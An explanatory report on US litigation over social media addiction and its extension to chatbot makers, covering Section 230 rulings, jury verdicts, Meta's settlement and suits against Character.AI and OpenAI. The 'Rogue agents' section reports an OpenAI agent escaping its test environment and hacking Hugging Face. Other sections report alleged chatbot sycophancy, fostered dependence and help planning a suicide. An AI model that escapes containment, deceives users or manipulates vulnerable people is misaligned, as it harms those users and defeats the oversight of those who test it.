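| Main obstacle | Section 230 bars most claims of this kind | She has to show that the design harmed her, whatever the posts were about |

The design claim also fits the campaigners' case much better. In their 300-page joint complaint, filed in May 2023, the young users accused the companies of spacing out rewards unpredictably and linking them to an action "like pulling a lever". Tristan Harris had compared an inbox to a slot machine ten years earlier. The young users also set out the financial motive, which is that children have more free time than adults and so see more ads. Kuhl began her ruling by asking whether a company may maximise its advertising revenue at the expense of young users' health, a question close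 to the incentive framing.

However, the complaint mixed claims about design with claims about content. It linked eating disorders both to the time girls spent on the apps and to "thinspiration" posts and an advertisement that promoted anorexia. Kuhl noticed the overlap and wrote that a critical factor in her decision was that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged harm from the design.

### Two judges, two routes

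Kuhl oversees California's coordinated proceeding, which puts similar lawsuits from several courts before one judge. In October 2023 she ruled on the companies' demurrer, a request to dismiss claims that would fail even if every alleged fact were true. She dismissed seven of the nine types of claim, including all four that relied on product-liability law. She allowed the claims of ordinary negligence against all the companies and fraudulent concealment against Meta to proceed.

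Strict product liability would have given the plaintiffs an important advantage, because it makes a manufacturer liable for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove carelessness. Kuhl held that social media platforms aren't "products" under product-liability law. She reasoned that they aren't tangible, that people use them in very different ways, and that negligence law was flexible enough to deal with a new technology. The product-liability claim for defective design therefore failed in her court, but the argument about design still reached a jury as a claim that the companies had designed their apps carelessly.

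The federal courts had gathered their own cases before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. She also refused to dismiss them in November 2023, as The Verge Today's *Meta google tiktok snap social media addiction lawsuits* (2023) reported. California's rules had required Kuhl to keep a whole claim if any of the facts alleged could support it. Gonzalez Rogers instead asked, for each feature of the apps, whether a company could fix it without publishing less of what its users post.

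Under that test, Section 230 protected the endless feed, the recommendation algorithms, and the absence of default time limits or night-time blocks, but not weak age checks, poor parental controls or obstacles to deleting an account. It also didn't protect the failure to offer tools that let a teenager limit her own use, because a company can offer them and remain free to publish, while a compulsory limit would stop it from publishing to her for part of the day. The plaintiffs could still argue that the companies should have warned users about the risk of addiction.

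She also declined to decide whether a whole platform is a product, but held that some features could be. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that this approach is better than Kuhl's. Companies build a feature once and distribute it to millions of strangers, and courts created strict liability for factory goods because they were distributed in the same way. The article answers Kuhl's point about differing uses by comparing an app to a hammer, which is a product whether someone uses it to build a house or hang a picture. The comparison works well for an age check or an autoplay switch, but less well for a recommendation algorithm, because whether it harms a user may depend on what it recommends to her.

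Another California court allowed product-liability claims against Snap over the deaths of teenagers who had bought fentanyl from people they met on Snapchat. It called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy". California's trial courts still disagree on this issue, but it has become less urgent because plaintiffs have succeeded with negligence claims.

In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 didn't bar the state's case over Instagram, because the alleged harm came from the design and not from the content, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). In August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected appeals by Meta and TikTok, which allowed over 3,000 federal lawsuits to continue, as Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) reported.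 But the court held only that the companies had appealed too early. It didn't decide whether Section 230 bars the lawsuits, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs. The companies can raise that question again once a case in the lower court ends.

### The trials of 2026

Only two of the main cases that reached or approached trial in 2026 produced a verdict.

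| Case | Outcome | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico against Meta | Jury verdict on 24 March: $375 million. Judge's order on 6 August: another $567 million | Meta said it would appeal the order |
| Kaley against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury verdict on 25 March: $6 million | Both companies appealed in July |
| Breathitt County schools, Kentucky, against four companies | Settled in May, shortly before trial | More than 1,600 districts have sued |
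| States against Meta, Oakland | Settled on 26 August, during the trial | The judge approved the settlement |
| Second individual case, Los Angeles | Meta settled on 30 October, and Snap's settlement followed on 2 November | No verdict |

Kaley, whose surname the court withheld, was 20 and said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. Her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, while Meta's and YouTube's lawyers repeatedly questioned whether the evidence strayed into content that Section 230 protects. The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The jury found that both companies had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms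 and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley.

The jury awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70%. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, as Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reported. Meta's total share was $4.2 million, about what it earned every 11 minutes in 2025. The threat comes from the number of cases. If 3,000 lawsuits each ended in a $6 million verdict, they would cost the industry $18 billion.

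Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in early July and YouTube followed on 13 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). An appeals court could uphold the award, reduce it, order another trial or decide that Section 230 should have stopped the case. The verdict is good evidence that a jury can accept a design claim, but it doesn't yet show whether the claim will survive appeal.

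New Mexico used a different law. The state accused Meta of deceiving consumers and of unfair conduct in designing its apps, and the New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately avoided suing the company as a publisher. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In August a judge declared Instagram and Facebook a public nuisance, a harm to the whole community. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports that $420 million of the $567 million is for treatment. The judge also ordered new safeguards, but only for children in New Mexico and without a deadline, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

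In the second Los Angeles case, Meta settled during jury selection. Kitson (2026) reported in *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* that Snap settled two days before opening statements. Settling lets a company avoid a bad verdict and an appeal that might set a precedent against it, and plaintiffs get money without years of waiting. However, the public learns less about whether the claims are true.

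A settlement can strengthen a company's position. In *Taken for a Googley Ride*, Boninger (2026) found that Breathitt County's settlement with Google entrenched Google's products in the district's schools and released the company from responsibility for future harm. Hundreds of other districts may use the settlement as a template, but she advises them to refuse such terms.

### What Meta agreed to change

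The largest settlement came from the states' trial in Oakland. Meta had calculated that the states' demands amounted to over $1.4 trillion (Ars Technica, *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial*, 2026). On 26 August, less than ten days after the trial began, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). About $12 billion is guaranteed. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

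Reports differ on how many attorneys general signed. Bansal and Hendrix count 52, as does the main text of Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). The announcement's search-engine summary gives 51, as does ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026), a report from that morning. The lower number is probably an early count. Meta puts the total payment slightly higher, at about $18 billion, of which $12.7 billion is unconditional.

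Most of the new rules will last ten years and apply to users under 18 in the participating states and territories:

- **Time:** Teenagers get two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook combined, unless a parent lifts the limit.
- **Night:** Both apps block feeds and posting between midnight and 6 a.m. by default.
- **Interruptions:** The apps mute most notifications during school hours and prompt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous use.
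- **Age checks:** Within a year, Meta has to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults, and meet set levels of accuracy.
- **Oversight:** An independent auditor gets access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general.

The limits don't apply to private messages. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out that the settlement doesn't address endless scrolling. Autoplay and personalised recommendations stay on unless teenagers or their parents turn them off. Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law brings cases against technology companies, objects that the settlement relies too much on parents and doesn't change the algorithms that keep children on the apps.

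Section 230 can't fully explain what the settlement leaves out. In 2023 Gonzalez Rogers held that the law protected the endless feed, but she also held that it protected the absence of night blocks and default time limits, and Meta has now agreed to add both. The states obtained changes through negotiation that her ruling suggested they might not have won on a design claim.

Meta owes the remaining $5 billion or so only if its rivals accept similar restrictions and payments, in which case it would also have to extend its night block and tighten its daily limit. Bansal and Hendrix name the rivals as TikTok, YouTube and Snap, while Meta's announcement mentions only the first two. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Harris had made the same point about competition for years. If its rivals joined, Meta would pay more but would no longer lose teenagers to them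 in the evening.

The money alone is unlikely to change Meta's business. Spread over ten years, $12 billion is about $1.2 billion a year, or roughly two days of Meta's 2025 revenue. The auditor may matter more, because outsiders have rarely had this kind of access. Meta doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but it does have to write a plan to correct any serious weakness. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects that the states will have to keep the reports confidential. If so, parents won't be able to check whether the limits work.

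### Can anyone separate a feed from what is in it?

Meta's best defence is that Kaley was addicted to what other people had posted and not to the platforms themselves. It made this argument in June, when it asked Kuhl to throw out Kaley's verdict (Varona, 2026, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The intuition behind it is that nobody would scroll through an endless feed of blank pages. By this reasoning, a lawyer who complains about autoplay is really complaining that the company published another video.

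Earlier decisions partly support the plaintiffs, because the cases against Yahoo and the website went ahead even though they also depended on material that users had posted. A night-time block also works the same way whether the feed shows football or diets, so a company can comply without judging any posts.

Recommendation algorithms are harder to separate from content, since their purpose is to choose it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about which posts to include in a feed and how to arrange them as expression. It left open whether the same applies to an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour and follows no standards of its own. The campaigners' description of feeds as machines that promote whatever holds attention therefore helps the plaintiffs, because a company has a stronger claim to free speech if it can point to editorial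 rules.

Civil-liberties groups disagree about how much protection from lawsuits companies should have. The Electronic Frontier Foundation criticised the Ninth Circuit for making companies wait to appeal. It warns that services will filter what people write in advance, remove lawful posts when someone threatens a weak lawsuit, or stop hosting discussion. Its concern is more convincing for small services than for Meta. A volunteer-run forum may not be able to afford a trial, even one it would win, so protection that comes only after the trial would help it little. EPIC, which also campaigns for digital rights, took the plaintiffs' side.

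The companies' other main defence is to dispute causation. Meta said after Kaley's verdict that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Research on teenagers gives this argument some support, since average effects are small and disputed. Google also said that YouTube is a streaming service, not social media.

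But the jury had a narrower question. In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would say contributed to the harm. It must be more than trivial, but it needn't be the only cause. Small average effects don't refute Kaley's claim, because one heavy user could still be seriously harmed. Her verdict also doesn't refute the researchers who doubt that social media explains the rise in teenage depression. Nobody can observe how she would have fared without Instagram and YouTube, so the jurors had to infer it from testimony about her life. One of them, Victoria, said they had wanted the companies "to feel it", while another said they had followed the law as the court explained it. The second Los Angeles case ended before opening statements, so it didn't show whether another jury would reach the same conclusion about a different teenager.

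## How far has the same legal theory worked against chatbot makers?

Some of the lawyers who sued over social media feeds were also among the first to sue over chatbots. Matthew Bergman founded the Social Media Victims Law Center in 2021 to sue over harm to young people's mental health. In October 2024, his firm and Tech Justice Law filed what they call the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company, according to a petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). Their client was Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide that February after months of talking with characters on Character.AI. The Center for Humane Technology advised on the case.

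Other lawyers from the social media cases have also sued OpenAI. The Lanier Law Firm, whose founder Mark Lanier won Kaley's case against Meta and YouTube, joined Bergman's firm and Tech Justice Law in their cases against OpenAI. Matthew Platkin took part in the states' case against Meta as attorney general of New Jersey. He has since left office and sued OpenAI on behalf of a user, as NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports.

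### Is a chatbot a product?

Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to pass as people, that some had drawn her son into romantic and sexual conversations, and that one had posed as a therapist. Her lawyers also alleged that the company wanted long, intimate conversations as data for training its models, a different motive from the one in the social media cases.

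On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. She dismissed a claim that the company had inflicted emotional distress on purpose, but allowed most of the other claims to proceed, including those for negligence and strict product liability and those against Google.

Conway held that a chatbot is a product for only part of the case, though lawyers still dispute that reading. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the failure to check users' ages, and not from ideas or expressions in the conversations. The social media plaintiffs had drawn the same line between design and content. Conway went further than Judge Kuhl, who had refused to treat social media platforms as products at all. But Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue, and other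 courts don't have to follow her.

The line between a chatbot's design and its words is hard to maintain, because much of Garcia's complaint was about what the characters had written to her son. Conway reasoned that those conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Taken literally, that reasoning would turn almost any complaint about a chatbot's words into a complaint about its design, since everything a chatbot writes depends on its design.

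The company also relied on the First Amendment, citing older cases in which families had blamed a song or a role-playing game for a suicide and lost. Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the defendants hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count as speech.

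No higher court reviewed that reasoning. In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. In one family's case, the design-defect claim had survived the stage at which most earlier suits against online services failed. That was enough to produce a settlement, but no jury had yet accepted the claim.

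### *Raine* and the California cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, that it became his closest confidant, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but did not end the conversations. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse some other requests outright, such as those for copyrighted text, so the family argues that it could have done the same here.

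In an amended complaint that October, the Raines said more about engagement. They allege that OpenAI loosened its rules on conversations about suicide twice, in May 2024 and February 2025, so that ChatGPT would keep talking where it had once refused. They say Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 a day in April. The timing fits their account, but a teenager in a worsening crisis might also write more, so the numbers alone can't show that the February change caused the increase.

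In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar anyone from using it for self-harm. Its other defences included Section 230. The two sides' counts can both be accurate, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still continue the conversation that made the helpline necessary.

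Bergman's firm and Tech Justice Law filed seven more suits that month, some for the families of people who had died and others for users who said ChatGPT had fed their delusions. In their petition to bring the cases together, the lawyers listed five features that they said fostered dependence: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, an "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement", and availability at all hours. They compared ChatGPT's spread with that of social media and called the harms "design-based". They also said chatbots can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users, which goes beyond what researchers have established.

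On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition and grouped 12 cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a coordinated proceeding like the one Kuhl oversees for social media. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the common issue as whether GPT-4o was a defective product. Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site but didn't rule on whether the claims were sound.

OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT. Coordination saves a defendant from arguing the same point before several judges who may disagree, but it delayed the Raines' case, which was the oldest. Murphy paused all 12 cases, including any further argument over whether the complaints were legally adequate, until a judge was assigned to them. The order made OpenAI's separate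 request for a pause unnecessary.

Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026 and expect them to join the existing group of cases, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

### Which features could a company change without touching the words?

The chatbot version of Judge Gonzalez Rogers's feature-by-feature test is whether the company could fix a feature without deciding what the chatbot may write. The answers below come from applying her approach to the features in the complaints and aren't a court's findings.

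| Feature | Closest parallel in a feed | Could OpenAI fix it and leave the words alone? |
|---|---|---|
| No stopping point, at any hour | Endless scrolling | Yes, with a time limit |
| Memory that is on by default | Recommendations based on past behaviour | Yes, by leaving it off until a user asks for it |
| Questions that prolong a chat | Autoplay | Partly, because the questions are themselves words |
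| Human-like manner | None | No |
| Sycophancy | A feed that favours whatever people like | No |

Platkin's case is about the third row. According to NJBIZ's account of the complaint, his client repeatedly asked ChatGPT to stop ending its replies with questions and suggestions, but it kept going back to them. If she can prove that, she has a stronger claim than users who found the questions annoying, because she had told the product to stop. Her lawyers would still have to show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to do this to hold her attention, since a model can also lose track of an instruction or misapply it.

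OpenAI has given the plaintiffs some help with the first row. On the day the Raines sued, it wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training weaken. Any harm from an endless feed comes from its content or the hours it takes up. But if OpenAI is right, a long chat is riskier than a short one that starts with the same question. A lawyer can therefore argue that the lack of a stopping point is a defect without first proving that ChatGPT should have refused a particular request.

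The old legal theory is hardest to apply to sycophancy and a human-like manner, because these features consist of words and a claim about them raises a free speech question. They are also the features most specific to chatbots, and the ones the Center for Humane Technology describes in its account of the "attachment economy".

### Whose words are they?

Section 230 protects a company only for information that somebody else provided, and it counts anyone who helps to create or develop the information, "in whole or in part", as a provider. When ChatGPT replies to a teenager, OpenAI's model writes the reply, and by training the model to answer in a certain way, OpenAI has at least helped to develop that reply. OpenAI could respond that the model learned from other people's writing and that the user's prompt steered it, but the prompt usually doesn't contain the advice that the family objects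 to. Character Technologies had a slightly better argument, because its users write the descriptions of many characters, but it didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case.

The free-speech question is harder in the chatbot cases. Meta's lawyers had to argue that arranging other people's posts is expression, whereas OpenAI's lawyers can start from sentences that would plainly be protected if a person had published them. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected claims against the publisher of a mushroom guide whose readers had eaten poisonous mushrooms, holding that product-liability law doesn't cover the ideas in a book. If the same reasoning applies to ChatGPT's answers, many of these suits should fail.

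Unlike a book, ChatGPT writes for one person, sometimes after that person has described a crisis, so its output is closer to private conversation. The First Amendment protects much private speech, but not all of it. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a man who had urged strangers online to end their lives. It struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it, including with words. If courts treated a chatbot's output like a person's speech, they could still hold a company responsible when the chatbot helped someone carry out a suicide plan, but it would be harder when the chatbot only flattered the user or agreed that his life was hopeless.

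Both sides have to be careful about how they describe the chatbot. A company that calls the replies its own expression undermines its defence under Section 230. But if it says that nobody at the company chose the words, judges may ask, as Conway did, why the words are speech at all. The families' most powerful evidence is usually the transcript, but the more they rely on it, the more their case looks like a claim about content.

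### Why the states sue over what OpenAI said

State attorneys general have mostly avoided this problem by suing over what companies told the public. A company's false statements about its own product are its own words, so Section 230 doesn't cover them, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. New Mexico had used consumer-protection law this way against Meta.

Early in 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue a chatbot company, Character Technologies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eleven days later, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). The states are investigating user engagement, among other subjects,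 according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names both OpenAI and Altman. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. But it begins with the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. Under that law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided and that its benefits don't outweigh. Proving that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT should be easier than proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

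Much of Florida's complaint against OpenAI would also apply to Meta with minor changes. The state alleges that OpenAI built in features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use", released them without proper age checks, collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, and told families the product was safe while knowing it was not. The state estimates that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT.

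Florida makes one argument against ChatGPT that would have made no sense against a social media feed. It treats the chatbot's use of "I", its emotional language and its description of itself as a friend as false statements that it has human characteristics. This turns the hardest row of the table into a claim about deception. The argument may not succeed, since most adults know that ChatGPT is a machine, and the legal test is whether a reasonable person would be misled. Florida responds that young users may not fully grasp the difference between a chatbot and a person, and that others may know it is a machine but think it is aware.

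Florida's account of the motive is weaker. It alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking "by any means" because long conversations produce training data, sell more expensive subscriptions and raise the company's market value. The complaint doesn't rely on advertising, although ChatGPT had carried ads for four months by then. The complaint's best example directly links a delusion to a single sale. Allan Brooks, one of the California plaintiffs, came to believe he had made a great mathematical discovery. According to Florida, ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory further, and he bought one immediately.

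Florida also calls sycophancy a "feature" that OpenAI designed to manipulate people. OpenAI describes the worst episode as a mistake that it reversed within days, and nothing it has published shows which account is right. Florida links Adam Raine's death to OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become overly supportive. But the admission concerned an update that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025, and Adam died earlier that month. The version he used may also have flattered him, but Florida would need other evidence to prove it.

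Florida also uses some research loosely in its complaint. It treats the link between heavy use and loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial as evidence of harm, although the link was only a correlation. It also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT wrote "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Without knowing what people had asked, nobody can tell how many of those answers should have been "no".

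Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, twice the maximum in New Mexico. If a court counted 75,000 violations, as the New Mexico jury did, the penalty would be $750 million, or about three months of ChatGPT's advertising revenue at its December 2026 rate. According to EPIC, Florida also wants a court to stop OpenAI from presenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent.

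### The eight suits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, seven weeks after Meta settled with the states, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix compared the complaints and found that the states share outside lawyers and that large passages are identical. Bergman called the suits "the most significant coordinated state action ever taken" against an AI company, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But the effort is much smaller than the 2023 litigation against Meta, which involved 42 attorneys general. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all the states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

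The main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. Bernard and Hendrix find that two other arguments closely follow the cases against social media companies. The states allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated emotion to increase engagement and build dependence, and that it collected children's data without proper consent or age checks. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends.

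Courts usually excuse vague praise that no sensible buyer would rely on, and OpenAI's line that safety is "core to our mission" may qualify. The states have a stronger case when they cite its pledge to give safety research a larger share of its computing power, or the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that it claimed for its app, because a court can compare those statements with what the company did.

OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading" protections for young people and would rather work with states on rules for the whole industry. In court it will probably also argue that ChatGPT's output is protected speech and that the people who were harmed were already in crisis. The speech argument is weaker against the states' suits than against the private ones, at least where the states object to OpenAI's own advertising. It becomes stronger if the states ask a judge to change how ChatGPT talks.

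### Rogue agents in a consumer case

Parts of the eight complaints have no counterpart in the litigation against Meta. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, exploited a software flaw to escape its test environment and reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led 15 states in demanding an explanation (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In a letter to the company, she wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

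The plaintiffs in the October suits cite that incident and OpenAI's admissions about it to argue that the company's agents commit computer crimes and deceive the people they are supposed to serve. Idaho's lawyers even wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". OpenAI replied that it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident.

Consumer law is an awkward fit for an escaped agent because the victim was another AI company, and Iowans who use ChatGPT for everyday tasks lost nothing. The states can still argue that OpenAI deceived consumers by advertising careful testing. Iowa also brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Iowa's August letter accused OpenAI of ordinary carelessness. To rule on that, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI checked its equipment properly, but not what goal, if any, the agent had.

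Florida had raised fears about loss of control in its case a month before the incident. It quotes Altman's 2015 warning that a superhuman machine might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. It also alleges that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on that problem but delivered 1% to 2%. Florida uses these passages to show that OpenAI knew of the danger and neglected it. The state has to prove only that OpenAI's actions on safety contradicted its statements, not that extinction is likely. But much of Florida's account of life inside OpenAI comes from a single *New Yorker* article, so the state will need documents and sworn testimony to support it.

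In their boldest request, the eight states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI*. A judge would have to decide what counts as aligned and what proof would be enough, and AI safety researchers have no agreed test for either. The order would ban the research if the judge read it strictly, but it would change very little if the judge accepted OpenAI's own assurances.

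Such an order would also have effects well beyond the state that won it. The judge in New Mexico could limit Meta's new safeguards to children in that state, because an app can have different settings in different places. OpenAI can't similarly train a separate model for Idaho, so a single state court would in effect regulate the company's research everywhere.

### What companies changed after the suits

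Companies began to change their products long before any court ordered them to.

| Date | Legal pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces a pop-up with a crisis line and a reminder after an hour of use |
| August to September 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI announces parental controls and releases them a month later |
| October to November 2025 | Several families' suits are pending | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s |
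| August 2026 | Florida has sued, and 42 states are investigating | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens |

The dates suggest that the suits influenced what the companies did, though the companies were also responding to reporters, regulators and legislators. OpenAI didn't always wait to be sued before making changes, since it introduced its break reminders three weeks before the Raines filed their suit.

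Character.AI went furthest by banning open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then reduced the allowance until it ended these chats in late November 2025. It offered teenagers tools for making stories and videos with its characters instead. For the campaigners, this was a rare case of a company giving up the activity they objected to instead of just adding a warning. The company could probably bear the lost business, since it said that minors made up less than a tenth of its users. The ban works only if the company can tell who is under 18.

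OpenAI's parental controls leave more to families. Florida complains that a child's account doesn't have to be linked to a parent's, that parents of linked accounts get alerts only in "limited situations", and that they can't see what a child has told ChatGPT. That privacy is partly a good thing, because a teenager who asks ChatGPT about violence at home may have good reason to keep the conversation from a parent. But since children can decline to link their accounts, the controls won't protect many of those whose parents are least involved.

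ChatGPT for Teens has stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the eight states' complaints may have happened before its release, which could help OpenAI argue that courts no longer need to order changes. The states doubt that the current version is safer. In early October Common Sense Media, a group that reviews products for children, reported that some of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens don't work as intended. It urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers.

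Under American rules of evidence, lawyers generally can't use a later repair to prove that a company was negligent, which makes it easier for companies to make their products safer while a case is pending. California makes an exception for strict product liability claims. If the judge in the coordinated cases treats ChatGPT as a product, the families' lawyers may be able to show a jury the parental controls and ask why OpenAI hadn't added them earlier.

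OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, ten days after Murphy's order, though it had announced the decision before he ruled. Some users protested that they were losing a companion. Because the model is no longer available in ChatGPT, jurors in the California cases will have to judge it mainly from saved conversations and OpenAI's own records.

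## What did hearings and new laws take from the fight over social media?

Unlike a lawsuit, which binds only the companies in it, a law can cover a whole industry, and legislators can pass one without first showing that a particular chatbot injured a particular child. When senators began holding hearings on AI in 2023, some said that Congress had failed on social media. They drew heavily on that experience, but the lesson they took from it changed from one hearing to the next.

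### What the witnesses blamed

At the 2019 hearing on persuasive technology, Tristan Harris blamed the advertising model and called for platforms to have the legal duties of a doctor or lawyer. In his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, he compared Facebook and Google to "a priest in a confession booth" who hears the confessions of two billion people and makes a living by influencing them for whoever pays. The comparison was exaggerated at the time, because platforms mostly guessed people's secrets from their clicks. It fits a chatbot with advertising better, since people tell chatbots their troubles outright, although OpenAI says it keeps ads away from sensitive subjects.

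Harris testified again in April 2021, this time to a Judiciary subcommittee, alongside policy executives from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Fox Business' *Ex-Google employee* reports that he said their business model was to create a society that is "addicted, outraged" and polarised. He gave the companies some credit for removing the worst material but argued that they were trapped in a model they couldn't change by themselves. At both hearings he was talking about everyone who used the platforms, as well as voters who didn't use them.

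Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened the Senate's first hearing on AI oversight, in May 2023, by playing a software clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had to act on AI before the threats became real. Of the three witnesses, Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a federal agency to license the most capable models and test, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wanted AI systems to undergo a safety review before wide release, as medicines do. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Senator Josh Hawley doubted that an agency would stay independent of the companies and suggested letting injured people sue.

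The senators took a lesson about timing from social media but said much less about incentives. Altman argued that the critique of social media didn't apply to OpenAI, because it had no advertising model and didn't try to maximise engagement. He said the company was so short of chips that it would be better off if people used its products less. His answer was reasonable in 2023 but became weaker in February 2026, when ChatGPT began to carry ads.

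By September 2025, the hearings had turned to children. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes that month's session of a Judiciary subcommittee as the first major hearing on the safety of AI chatbots. Matthew Raine testified that ChatGPT had spent "months coaching" his son Adam "towards suicide" (Raine (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). CADE's *Parents tell congress AI chatbots put children at risk* quotes Megan Garcia as saying of Character.AI that "the goal was never safety. It was to win a race for profit". A third parent, who testified as Jane Doe, said her son began to injure himself after using the same service.

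Garcia's explanation summed up the incentive framing. Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, raised a different concern. He told the senators that children who don't develop social skills have more trouble with mental and physical health throughout their lives, according to FOX 13 News' *Parents testify before Congress about the danger of artificial intelligence*. A chatbot could replace practicing those skills with other people even if its maker had no interest in holding anyone's attention.

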